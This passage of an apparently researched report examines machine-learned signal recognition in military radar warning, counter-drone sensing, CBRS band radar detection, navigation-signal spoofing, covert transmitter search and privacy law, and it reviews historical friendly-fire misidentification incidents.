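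An independent assessment, DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, judges the suite effective in the environment where the Air Force tested it, but says its performance in modern combat is unknown. The open-air ranges could not reproduce a modern set of threats. The Air Force also didn't collect comparison data from flights without EPAWSS, so nobody could measure how much the jamming helped. Ground and flight tests of the jamming gave inconsistent results, and DOT&E called the jamming only "potentially effective".

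Testers assessed the warning function in a ground laboratory, using a realistic mission data file and background signals like those an aircraft would meet. DOT&E reports that radar warning, location and jamming all needed improvement in some areas. The details are in a classified report, so the public does not know how often EPAWSS missed a radar or misidentified one.

The false alarms in the public summary came from EPAWSS's check of its own equipment, which during the tests sometimes reported faults that didn't exist. These are less serious than false missile warnings, but they can still affect how crews use the system. An earlier DOT&E report, quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, warned that if the cockpit showed the system's status wrongly, crews might lose confidence in EPAWSS or be unaware of a real failure.

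DOT&E also found a problem with the library, describing the software for building mission data files as hard to use and too slow for the Air Force's updated requirements. The squadron that programs the files reported 20 deficiencies in the software. This is independent evidence that the delays described in RAND's interviews also affect a new system.

The US Air Force approved full-rate production of the F-15's electronic warfare suite in early 2025 and awarded Boeing $615.8 million to install the kits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*. Military Embedded Systems' *Electronic warfare system from BAE Systems to equip Korean air force jets* reports an order for South Korea's F-15K fighters as well.

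Later testing has not yet filled the gap. DOT&E reported that the Air Force tested the F-15EX, which carries EPAWSS, in a large exercise in fiscal year 2025. Observers from DOT&E and the Air Force's test centre judged the exercise too unrealistic for them to use the data.

DOT&E's summary doesn't mention machine learning, so EPAWSS is not evidence for or against learned recognisers. A learned receiver would have to be tested on the same test ranges, though, and if those ranges cannot reproduce modern enemy radars, they also cannot supply realistic training examples of them.

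### From matching to learning

Vedula and colleagues distinguish two ways to go beyond a fixed library. An adaptive system allows for variations that engineers have foreseen, such as a damaged antenna that changes a known radar's signal. A cognitive system uses machine learning to handle changes nobody foresaw, and it keeps learning during use. It can analyse a radar's behaviour as well as its waveform. For example, it may treat a radar as threatening if it suddenly switches on, changes waveform and keeps its beam on the aircraft.

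The study rated cognitive systems in the middle of a nine-level readiness scale because nobody had yet fielded them or trained them on large amounts of real data. It cited early work by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, whose researchers built a convolutional network to recognise modulations such as AM, FM and phase shift keying. A DARPA official described the test problems as somewhat simpler than the real ones. DARPA also led two programmes on countering unfamiliar emitters, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures and Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare.

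The Air Force was already automating some matching on the ground with a squadron's software tool called VIPR, which compared intercepted signals with the databases and accepted close matches as well as exact ones. At the time of the study, developers were adding limited machine learning to the next version to make matching faster and possibly more accurate. The study gives no error rates for either version.

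Vedula and colleagues advise starting with recorded data and large surveillance aircraft before putting learned systems into fighter cockpits. An analyst on the ground has time to check a system's answer, but a pilot has to act on it within seconds. The main obstacle they identify is that recordings of enemy signals are scarce, often poor in quality and usually unlabelled, so methods that work well on faces or speech don't transfer easily.

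They raise two further problems with systems that learn in flight. Two aircraft with the same equipment could learn different things on different missions, so that one classifies a signal as a threat and the other does not. And if testers use their own transmitters to imitate enemy radars, the system may learn the quirks of those transmitters. Laboratory studies of radio fingerprints make the second problem credible.

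### Raytheon's learned warning receiver

In February 2025, RTX (2025) announced that its subsidiary Raytheon had completed flight tests of what it called the first warning receiver with machine learning for a fourth-generation aircraft, the generation that includes the F-16. The Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System (CADS) adds a graphics processor to an existing receiver to run AI models, so an air force would not have to replace the receiver.

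According to FlightGlobal, Raytheon's tests took place in December 2024 at an Air National Guard range near Tucson, Arizona, on the company's own F-16 test aircraft. Shephard Media's *Raytheon completes flight test on AI-powered radar system for fourth-generation aircraft* also mentions an Air National Guard F-16. Flights on a military aircraft would suggest that a military user took part, but the published results come from Raytheon in either case.

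Raytheon says that CADS processes data with almost no delay, runs algorithms from other companies and ranks threats for the crew. The speed claim is plausible, because small neural networks can classify a signal in well under a millisecond. FlightGlobal says that receivers using machine learning can in general analyse more signals, classify them more accurately and resist deception better. Published research gives reason to doubt the claim about deception, since small, calculated changes to a signal have fooled many machine-learning recognisers.

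FlightGlobal's account doesn't include the detection rate, the number of false warnings per flight hour or the number of active emitters. It also omits the unmodified receiver's performance on the same flights, so the benefit of the learned part is unknown. It is unclear whether the radars on the range had supplied the training data. If they had, the tests were closer to a matched laboratory benchmark than to a first encounter with an enemy radar.

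TWZ's *AI-Enabled Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capability Plugs Into F-16's Existing Radar Warning Receiver* (2025), which draws on an interview with a Raytheon executive, presents CADS as a step towards systems that adapt to threats missing from their library. The article describes no test of that ability. To demonstrate it, Raytheon would have to leave some radars out of the training data, then report how often the receiver recognised them as threats and how often it gave the same warning for harmless signals.

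CADS has a large potential market because it plugs into the ALR-69 receiver. TWZ reports that the F-16, the KC-46 tanker and the C-130 cargo aircraft are among the aircraft that carry the receiver, and that the Navy's MQ-25 tanker drone will carry it too. Raytheon told FlightGlobal that it expected purchases for several types of aircraft in early 2025, and Defense Daily's *RTX Completes Flight Testing Of AI-Powered Radar Warning Receiver* reported talks with several potential customers.

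In October 2026 Seapower Magazine published Raytheon's announcement of a contract from the US Navy's research office, *Raytheon to advance target-detection capabilities for naval radars* (2026). The company will develop signal-processing software that lets the Navy's SPY-6 radars detect smaller objects at greater distances, and will test it in the laboratory and the field. Work will continue until 2031. The announcement refers only to "advanced" algorithms and doesn't mention machine learning, so it is unclear whether the project uses it.

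### Testing receivers against real signals

The US Army is replacing the radar warning receivers on its helicopters, some of which use a design more than 30 years old. DOT&E reports that two Apache helicopters carried the new model, the APR-39E(V)2, over a test range at China Lake in California, where crews flew against the range's surface threats. The crews also flew near Los Angeles to test the receiver amid a city's radio traffic.

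A city is a good test of false alarms because it contains a huge number of harmless signals, many of which the receiver's designers did not choose. The Army measured how quickly pilots responded to an alert and how accurately the receiver showed a signal's direction. DOT&E planned to give its verdict in a classified report, so the test yields no public error rate. The office doesn't say whether the receiver uses machine learning.

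Realistic enemy signals are harder for testers to find than harmless ones. DOT&E says most tests of the EA-37B, an Air Force jamming aircraft, used less advanced threats, and calls this a limitation across the Defense Department. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force also moves some tests into simulators because adversaries could observe them in the open air. A simulator can contain more advanced threats than a range, but its results depend on how accurately it models the enemy's radar.

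### Finding drones by radio and by radar

The Australian company DroneShield makes equipment that finds drones by their radio links. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*, the company has launched RfAI-3, a detection engine designed to identify both known and uncatalogued drone emissions.

This is the maker's statement of what the product is for, not a trial result, and it could mean several things. A receiver can notice a strong new signal without knowing that it comes from a drone. With more difficulty, it might recognise that the signal resembles the control and video links drones generally use. It cannot identify a model it has never encountered, unless the new drone reuses a radio link from a known one.

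Henneke and Kurth's tests on unfamiliar signals suggest that the middle version is possible but imperfect. Even a low false alarm rate may produce too many false alarms in a busy area. For example, a detector that received a million harmless Wi-Fi and Bluetooth bursts an hour and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms an hour.

An opponent can also avoid radio recognition by flying a drone on a stored route with its transmitter off, so that there is no signal to recognise. The office experiment by Gazit and colleagues showed that interference can hide a transmitting drone too, at least over a few metres. Radar can still detect a drone that is not transmitting, but it has to distinguish a small, slow object from birds and ground clutter.

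The US Army's Sentinel A4 radar is meant to detect, classify and track drones as well as rockets, cruise missiles and aircraft. The Army tested it in early 2025 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports that the test used neither production-standard radars nor realistic networks, and did not include the weapons meant to act on the radar's tracks. The office had told the Army that its test plan was inadequate.

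The Army then planned a second phase for early 2026, with one production radar and two prototypes. It would include the electronic warfare tests missing from the first phase. An older Sentinel A3 would be at the same site, but the Army decided not to compare it directly with the A4. A comparison would have been a cheap way to find out whether the new radar is better. DOT&E doesn't say whether the A4 uses machine learning to classify targets, and its account of the first phase gives no figures for drones detected or birds mistaken for drones.

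The war in Ukraine has made both kinds of detection more urgent. *Army will soon deliver first batch of detection tools* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes US Army officials as saying that an enemy there can detect virtually any emission and strike its source within minutes. This is a user's account of how dangerous it has become to transmit, and it does not include how much of the detection relies on learned recognition or how often it picks the wrong source.

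### Command posts that monitor themselves

The Army's response includes the Spectrum Situational Awareness System, a kit that shows units their own emissions. In late August 2026, officials told reporters that the Army would deliver the first nine within three weeks, and 46 by July 2027. Two soldiers can carry the kit, which has two sensing nodes and also works in handheld form. The Army had paid the Ohio company 3dB Labs $6.1 million to develop and demonstrate it over 14 months.

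Soldiers place the kit where it can measure the signals from a brigade or division command post. It also picks out stray emissions, such as those from a mobile phone that someone should have switched off. The kit does not block these emissions, so soldiers have to find the source or message the unit concerned.

Lawrence doesn't say that the kit uses machine learning, and the basic job doesn't require it. A unit knows which radios it should be using, so the kit could compare measured signals with a list of permitted ones. Machine learning might help to distinguish the unit's phones from those of nearby civilians, but the officials didn't describe such a feature.

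The kit also helps units become harder to recognise. Lawrence reports that soldiers testing a new command system had begun "hiding in the spectrum", making a command post's emissions resemble the most common signals in the area. An enemy recogniser trained on older recordings of command posts would then rely on the wrong signal patterns. Unlike the attackers in most laboratory studies, the soldiers can cause this failure without knowing anything about the enemy's network.

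### Learned radar in the Chinese military press

In November 2026 the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, published an enthusiastic article on AI in radar by Wu Zhijian (2026), *人工智能擦亮"千里眼"* (roughly, "AI sharpens the far-seeing eye"). Wu reports that experts at a radar conference in Kraków in May 2026 agreed that AI had spread through every stage of radar technology and was becoming its core. He writes that cognitive radar is moving from concept to reality.

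The article describes three uses of AI in radar. Convolutional networks find faint features in an echo, while autoencoders, which rebuild a signal as Bai and colleagues' detector does, filter out clutter and interference. Radars that learn during battle recognise jamming and adjust their own settings to counter it. Networks identify types of target that older methods often misidentify, including stealthy targets and groups.

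Laboratory studies support parts of this, but Wu names no Chinese system and gives no test results. The article is therefore evidence of interest within the Chinese armed forces, but not of capability.

The claim about learning in battle is the boldest and the hardest to check. A radar in combat gets little reliable feedback, since it receives no information about which targets it missed. An enemy who knows the radar is learning could also send it misleading signals for days, then change behaviour when the attack begins. Wu does not discuss either problem. Vedula and colleagues also want the US Air Force to develop systems that learn in flight, but they warn that current methods for checking and approving software are not designed for such systems.

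### Errors in combat

None of these makers, users or testers gives an error rate from combat. DOT&E comes closest to measuring performance in combat, but it tests equipment before or soon after it enters service, on ranges that lack the most modern threats. Its detailed results are in classified reports. The makers of CADS and RfAI-3 describe what their products should do.

Armed forces themselves may not know how often their receivers miss radars or give false warnings. An aircrew whose receiver missed a radar will not find out unless something else reveals it, such as a missile launch. A crew that gets a false warning may manoeuvre, fly home and never learn that there was no threat. To count both kinds of error, analysts would need recordings of everything the receiver picked up and reliable intelligence about which radars were active at the time.

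Vedula and colleagues found that many aircraft could not make or keep such recordings, and they urged the Air Force to collect data from its fighters after every mission. They mainly wanted training examples for learned receivers, but the same recordings would also let the Air Force count the receivers' mistakes.

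## Spectrum monitoring by regulators and security services

Spectrum regulators mostly listen for mistakes and rule-breaking, such as a faulty amplifier or a transmitter on the wrong frequency. They have an advantage over military listeners because a licence usually specifies a transmitter's location, frequency, power, bandwidth and modulation, so a monitoring station can compare what it receives with what the licence allows.

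Suppose air traffic controllers hear music on their channel. Two monitoring stations each measure the direction of the signal, and the lines cross at a hilltop mast with dozens of transmitters. If a recogniser identifies the signal as wideband FM, inspectors can start with the broadcast transmitters. A recogniser can also scan thousands of channels overnight and list those whose modulation differs from the licensed type.

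Modulation recognition helps less with pirate radio, because pirate stations use the same FM as legal ones. Inspectors identify a pirate station by finding that nobody holds a licence for its frequency in that place, so they need a good licence database more than a neural network.

In a shared band, one user's right to transmit depends on whether another is active at that moment, so licences alone don't settle who may transmit, and a monitoring system has to decide within minutes. The US 3.5 GHz band is a well-documented example, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, has tested learned detectors for it.

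### Sharing a band with Navy radar

Navy ships use frequencies around 3.5 gigahertz for radar, including air traffic control radar. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, opened 3.55–3.70 gigahertz to commercial networks on condition that they give way to the radars. NIST describes three tiers of users. Federal radars and a few other established users have first priority, followed by companies that bought priority licences, then everyone else, who pay no licence fee.

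A network of coastal sensors, typically 100 to 200 kilometres apart, listens for the radars. When a sensor detects one, it alerts a central computer service called a spectrum access system, which has 300 seconds to clear the radar's protection area. It does so by moving commercial base stations to other frequencies, reducing their power or turning them off.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages the federal government's own use of spectrum. Its test procedure, *Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Carroll and colleagues, 2017), requires a sensor to detect a radar with 99% probability within 60 seconds when the pulses arrive at −89 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) per megahertz, or about a trillionth of a watt. With the time allowed for evacuation added, a radar could be on the air for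 about six minutes before the last commercial station gives way. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (Baduwal and Paudel, 2026), a survey of detection methods, gives 60 seconds as the limit for detection and evacuation together, but the official documents treat them as separate steps.

The testers add background noise at −109 dBm per megahertz, so the pulses are 100 times stronger than the noise. Variety makes the task harder, because the sensor has to recognise five families of pulse, with widths, repetition rates and chirps that the testers vary at random. The families cover planned radars as well as current ones, so a detector trained only on today's main radar could fail the test. Sanders and colleagues expect manufacturers to adapt if a future radar falls outside these families.

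The rule also doesn't require a sensor to catch every pulse. *Distinction Between Radar Declaration and Pulse Burst Detection* (Sanders, 2017) distinguishes detecting a burst of pulses from declaring that a radar is present. The beam of the Navy's SPN-43 air traffic control radar sweeps past a sensor about 15 times a minute. If one detected sweep were enough for a declaration and the sweeps were independent, a sensor that caught only 27% of them would still declare the radar within a minute 99% of the time. However, declaring on one detected sweep would also produce more false alarms than requiring more.

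### The cost of each error

If a sensor misses a ship's radar, commercial base stations keep transmitting. Their signals raise the noise in the radar's receiver and can hide aircraft, and the crew may not know why. After a false alarm, commercial users lose capacity or service unnecessarily. None of the five performance indicators that Sanders and colleagues list limits false alarms. Those losses fall on the companies that run the sensors and on their customers, who have their own reasons to keep false alarms low.

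If a sensor can't establish whether a radar is active, the rules require the system to act as if one is. The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) explains that this includes a sensor that has lost power. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the sensor operator Federated Wireless warned that power cuts could shut down about 500 commercial devices serving thousands of customers, many of whom would need them for storm news.

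The FCC let Federated treat the protection areas as empty while the sensors were cut off, until 18 September at the latest. Federated had to protect the areas immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Pentagon told it to. The order cites five similar waivers from earlier in 2026, so this is a recurring problem, which a more accurate detector would not solve.

Sensors also restrict nearby commercial stations when no radar is present. Baduwal and Paudel report that the combined interference at a sensor's input must stay around −109 dBm per megahertz, so the stations have to keep their signals weak. A detector that tolerated more interference would let the stations transmit closer to the coast or at higher power.

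### Learned and classical detectors on recorded radar

*Deep Learning Classification of 3.5 GHz Band Spectrograms* (Lees, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2018) compared thirteen detectors on signals that NIST had recorded near San Diego and Virginia Beach, for two months at each site. Each recording was a one-minute spectrogram, a picture of energy over time and frequency. One of the researchers labelled 4,491 of them by eye for the Navy's SPN-43 radar. Another Navy radar in a neighbouring band often leaked into the spectrograms as horizontal streaks.

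The two classical methods measured energy near the SPN-43's normal operating frequencies, and the better one also looked for peaks at the radar's sweep interval. The other eleven methods learned from examples. The researchers tested them on 509 spectrograms, about half of which contained the radar. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect detector.

| Detector | Score | Time per decision |
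|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.997 | 1.89 ms |
| Inception-v1, a large image-recognition network | 0.994 | 8.45 ms |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.991 | 4.43 ms |
| Energy detector matched to the radar's sweeps | 0.884 | 0.40 ms |

The differences among the top three were not statistically significant. The linear support vector machine did about as well as the best deep networks, so the gain came from learning on real examples rather than from using a deep network. Several larger networks did badly. ResNet-50 scored 0.622, and two networks of 16 and 19 layers did no better than guessing, perhaps because the training set had only 4,285 examples.

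Individual recordings show how the methods fail. In one, strong leakage from the neighbouring radar caused the energy detector to report an SPN-43 in every channel, while the small network made no mistakes. In another, with weak leakage, the network gave several false alarms and the energy detector gave none. In a third, the network found two SPN-43 signals, one of them barely visible, and the energy detector missed both.

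At one setting, the network found the radar in 97% of the channels that contained it and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A sensor that checked eleven channels every minute would perform 15,840 checks a day, so a 1% error rate would produce about 158 false alarms a day where no radar was present. Requiring repeated detections or using a stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the sensor would then miss more radars.

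The 97% can't be compared with the required 99%, because nobody knew how strong each recorded radar signal was. The scores also measure agreement with what one person saw in the pictures, so a radar signal too faint to see counted as absent. The researchers trained the small network 100 times and kept the version that did best on the test set, so its score is probably slightly too high.

The study doesn't show that learning beats the best classical methods either. Lees and colleagues used spectrograms, which lack phase information, so they could not test detectors that compare the signal with the known shape of a radar pulse. Caromi, Souryal and Yang, also at NIST, designed detectors that exceeded the official requirement under interference from commercial 4G signals (*Detection of Incumbent Radar in the 3.5 GHz CBRS Band*, 2018). One that used the known pulse shape needed the radar's peak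 to be only 10 dB above the interference, where the requirement assumes 20 dB. Very strong leakage from the neighbouring band could still push its false alarm rate to 40%.

Later machine-learning detectors tolerate more interference than earlier ones. *Pushing the Boundaries in CBRS Band* (2025) reviews one that exceeded 99% accuracy when the radar was 17 dB stronger than interference and noise combined, and another that detected every radar at 12 dB by combining seven spectrograms. The paper found no earlier study that had shown robust detection below 12 dB. Baduwal and Paudel warn that most such systems were trained on labelled data in controlled conditions and may do worse on a real coast. These results are for candidate detectors and do not show that the sensors now on the coast use neural networks.

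### The band in 2026

More than 400,000 commercial devices use the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) band, according to *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that 96.3% of the band's radios were in the free tier in July 2026. Free-tier users have the lowest priority, so false alarms could harm them most.

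The largest recent gain for commercial stations came from a revised model of how their signals add up at a radar, which NTIA (2024) announced in June 2024. Under the old model, commercial stations had to stay off the air over a wider area than necessary. The revision was to give about 72 million more people uninterrupted service.

Verizon wants a new class of much more powerful devices in the band, and AT&T has suggested moving the current users out and auctioning it. The FCC has asked about higher power in a proceeding that was still pending in May 2026. Andy Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped design the sharing system, told a webinar that month at New America, a think tank, that higher power would enlarge the zones around Navy radars where free users could lose access. Each radar detection, including a false one, would then affect more people.

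Google will stop running its spectrum access system on 10 June 2027. *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Federated already had about 85% of the market in June 2026. With fewer operators, a flaw in one company's sensors or software would affect more of the band.

### Weather satellites and mobile phones

US phones transmit near 1.7 gigahertz, in frequencies that weather satellites also use to send data to the ground. The satellite's signal is weak when it arrives, so a phone network near a ground station can drown it out. A monitoring system has to identify which of the two signals is present.

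A study presented in Salt Lake City in August 2026 tested machine-learned signal recognition for spectrum monitoring. The engineers trained 28-layer convolutional networks on twelve kinds of signal, with a separate network for each range of bandwidths. Most of the training signals were simulated. Each network takes in 40,000 I/Q samples at a time, about 40 times as many as a RadioML 2018 recording.

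The engineers then tested the networks on real signals from five weather satellites and from 4G and 5G phones, recorded at an NTIA field site near Boulder, Colorado. The networks identified both groups and did best on the phone signals, which use OFDM and look quite different from the satellites' BPSK and QPSK signals.

This test was easier than a regulator's task because the field site is a radio quiet zone and an array of eight antennas pointed at each satellite to strengthen its signal. The real signals also covered only a few of the twelve classes. The hardest case is a satellite and a phone transmitting at once.

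The training signals contained noise, but signals near the ground also fade. In simulations by Safak and colleagues, the accuracy of a network trained with noise alone fell from 87.4% to 80.0% when the signals faded. Training on a mixture of conditions raised accuracy on fading signals to 85.6%.

### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Signals from GPS and similar satellites are even weaker, reaching the ground with about one-fiftieth of the power of the noise in an ordinary receiver. The receiver can recover them only because it knows the code that each satellite sends. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away is more than 10,000 times stronger than the satellite signals.

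Comparing the power in the band with a threshold is enough to detect a satellite-navigation jammer, because the band should contain nothing visible above the noise. Recognition is useful after detection, since many cheap jammers sweep rapidly across the band and a neural network can classify their sweeps much as it classifies radar chirps. Investigators could then link several incidents to one type of device, or perhaps to one lorry that passes an airport every morning.

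Spoofing means sending false navigation signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. A good spoofer copies the satellites' codes and modulation, so the receiver needs other evidence to detect it. Signals from a single spoofer all come from one direction, whereas real satellites are spread across the sky. The false signals may also be stronger than any satellite could produce, and the receiver's clock or position may jump when it switches to them. A learned detector can combine these clues, but its training data must include spoofers that raise their power slowly and avoid sudden jumps.

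### Searching for covert transmitters

Security services also search for unauthorised transmitters, such as a hidden microphone or a computer that leaks files by radio. They have no licence list to check against and often don't know what kind of signal to look for. They usually record the normal signals in a place, flag anything different, and have an analyst decide which differences matter.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, runs a programme on this problem. ODNI's *IARPA Announces Launch of SCISRS Program* (2021), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives its aim as detecting signals that may point to attempted data breaches. IARPA's *Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems* names Northrop Grumman, Expedition Technology and JASR Systems as the main contractors and divides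 the work into three phases:

- Signals designed to be hard to detect.
- Ordinary signals altered to carry extra information, or signals that imitate ordinary ones.
- Unintended emissions from equipment such as monitors and keyboards, which can reveal what someone is reading or typing.

The first phase, detection, is hard because the sender may spread a signal over such a wide band that it is 100 times weaker than the noise and adds only 1%, or 0.04 dB, to the total power. If the receiver's own noise level is uncertain by 0.1 dB, it cannot detect the signal from its power alone, however long it listens. Engineers call this limit the SNR wall. The detector must instead find some structure in the signal, such as a repeating code.

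In the second phase, knowing the signal's type doesn't help, because a false Wi-Fi signal still looks like Wi-Fi. Emitter identification might help, since a hidden device that uses the office printer's address would have different hardware flaws from the printer. In the third phase, the signal is an unintended emission from a monitor or keyboard, and its form depends on the make of the equipment.

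At the end of each phase, testers hide anomalies among ordinary radio traffic in two kinds of test site. They know what they hid, so they can count both misses and false alarms, which is rarely possible in real use. IARPA's description gives no results. It is also unclear how well the tests represent a real spy, who would choose a method the testers had not thought of.

IARPA's *Cutting Off Bad Actors' Access to Data* says that secure government buildings are already fairly well protected. Ships, temporary offices and outdoor sites are harder to protect because the owner controls less of what is nearby. The learned model of normal radio traffic is also least reliable in these places. In a temporary office, it may have only a day's recordings to learn from, so a visitor's new phone or a delivery van's radio would look as suspicious as a bug.

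### When recognising a device means tracking a person

A method that identifies a hidden transmitter by its hardware flaws can also identify a passer-by's phone. Many phones regularly change the address they broadcast to prevent tracking, but their hardware flaws stay largely the same. Someone with receivers at a few street corners could log each time a phone went past without decrypting any messages. If a phone spends every night in one house and every weekday in one office, those locations are probably enough to identify its owner.

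Errors cause a different harm, because a false match could record a person as being somewhere they had never been. If a receiver compared 5,000 passing phones a day with one stored radio fingerprint and wrongly matched one in 1,000, it would log five false sightings a day.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It doesn't mention radio fingerprints, but its preamble lists radio-frequency identification tags among the identifiers that can be linked to people. In 2016, under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Breyer* that even a temporary internet address can be personal data if a website's operator has a legal way to find out whose it is.

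By the same reasoning, a log of phones' radio fingerprints would very probably count as personal data. A shopping centre that kept one would need a legal basis, such as consent, would have to tell visitors, and could not keep the log longer than necessary. A record of a warship's radar is not personal data, because it doesn't relate to a private person.

The regulation does not apply to national security, which EU treaties leave to the member states, and police forces come under a separate directive. The organisations most likely to have the equipment and motive to fingerprint devices are therefore largely outside it. National surveillance laws govern what an intelligence service may record.

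## Accidents in which radar targets were misidentified

Armed forces rarely publish how often their crews misidentify targets in combat, but governments usually investigate when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft. Detailed public accounts exist for the four cases below. As far as public records show, none involved a learned recogniser. The crews used conventional automation, which follows rules written by engineers, and people decided to fire. The cases are still useful evidence because a learned recogniser would be part of the same chain of labels, checks and decisions.

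| Date | Who fired | What the target was | What the crew thought it was | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | US cruiser *Vincennes* | Iran Air Airbus | F-14 fighter | 290 |
| March 2003 | US Patriot missile battery | British Tornado jet | Missile that homes in on radars | 2 |
| January 2020 | Iranian missile unit near Tehran | Ukrainian Boeing 737 | Cruise missile | 176 |
| December 2024 | US cruiser *Gettysburg* | US Navy F/A-18 | Anti-ship cruise missile | 0 |

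The three American crews relied on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar operator sends a coded request and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with Iran's air force. The airliner climbed normally inside its air corridor, and its transponder sent a civilian code throughout.

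Soon after take-off, an operator on the ship received a single reply with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment checked for replies in a fixed area, which stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds as the aircraft flew away. Signals were travelling unusually far that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator reported an F-14, and the aircraft kept that label even though the code never appeared again. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

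The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed until the missiles hit it, but in the last minute a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on to him without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large display he was using couldn't show altitude. The captain had held fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar from it. He fired less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

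Navy medical specialists attributed the false altitude reports to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of one explanation unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The lead investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. He added that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

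Senior reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist thought the reports of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe thought they were probably not decisive. Crowe also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because the aircraft would otherwise have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Local instructions required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction.

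### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals. The Tornado had just begun its descent to a base in Kuwait.

The system classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

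The battery's crew sent an IFF request and got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't use the simpler, unencrypted form of IFF because it hadn't loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding airspace.

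The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, since procedures that lead a crew to destroy a friendly aircraft need changing. The Register (2004) described the troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology, but the ministry's summary calls them fully trained, which suggests that the training itself was more at fault than any lack of it.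 The same article mentions the death of Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whom another Patriot crew shot down in 2003 as he returned to his carrier.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that US forces were using. It expected retaliation and put its air defences on high alert, but kept Tehran's main airport open. About four hours later a mobile missile unit shot down Flight 752 shortly after take-off.

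Iranian investigators said that the unit's direction system was off by 105 degrees, though their first report put the error at 107 degrees (Binnie, 2020). An aircraft coming from the airport, southeast of the unit, would therefore seem to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

According to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which uses Iran's timings, the operator detected the airliner and judged it a threat at 06:13:56. He tried to report it 23 seconds later, but the message didn't reach his command centre. He fired 20 seconds after that without the required approval, and fired again 30 seconds later.

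The misalignment would have changed only the airliner's apparent direction, not its speed or climb. The Canadian team couldn't establish how well the unit displayed altitude or whether it had a working IFF system. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian-made IFF equipment may use a different frequency band from civilian transponders. Iranian officials said the military had approved the flight's engine start about 19 minutes before the missile launch. If so, part of the military knew about the flight, but there is no evidence that the operator did.

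The Canadian team argued that commanders should have noticed the misalignment, since nine flights had already left the airport that morning and would have appeared in the wrong place. Iranian investigators said the error arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54, and that it then stayed on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, which would have left little chance to notice the error. The Canadian team found the standby claim hard to believe because Iran's forces were on their highest alert at the time.

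The details of the operator's decision come largely from Iran's account, because only Iran has full access to the evidence. Its investigators treated the military's wider conduct as outside their remit. Canada wasn't neutral either, since it had lost 55 citizens and was pressing Iran for reparations.

### USS *Gettysburg*

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had fired drones and missiles at the ships that night. The cruiser's crew mistook a returning F/A-18 for another Houthi missile and shot it down. The jet's two crew members ejected. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

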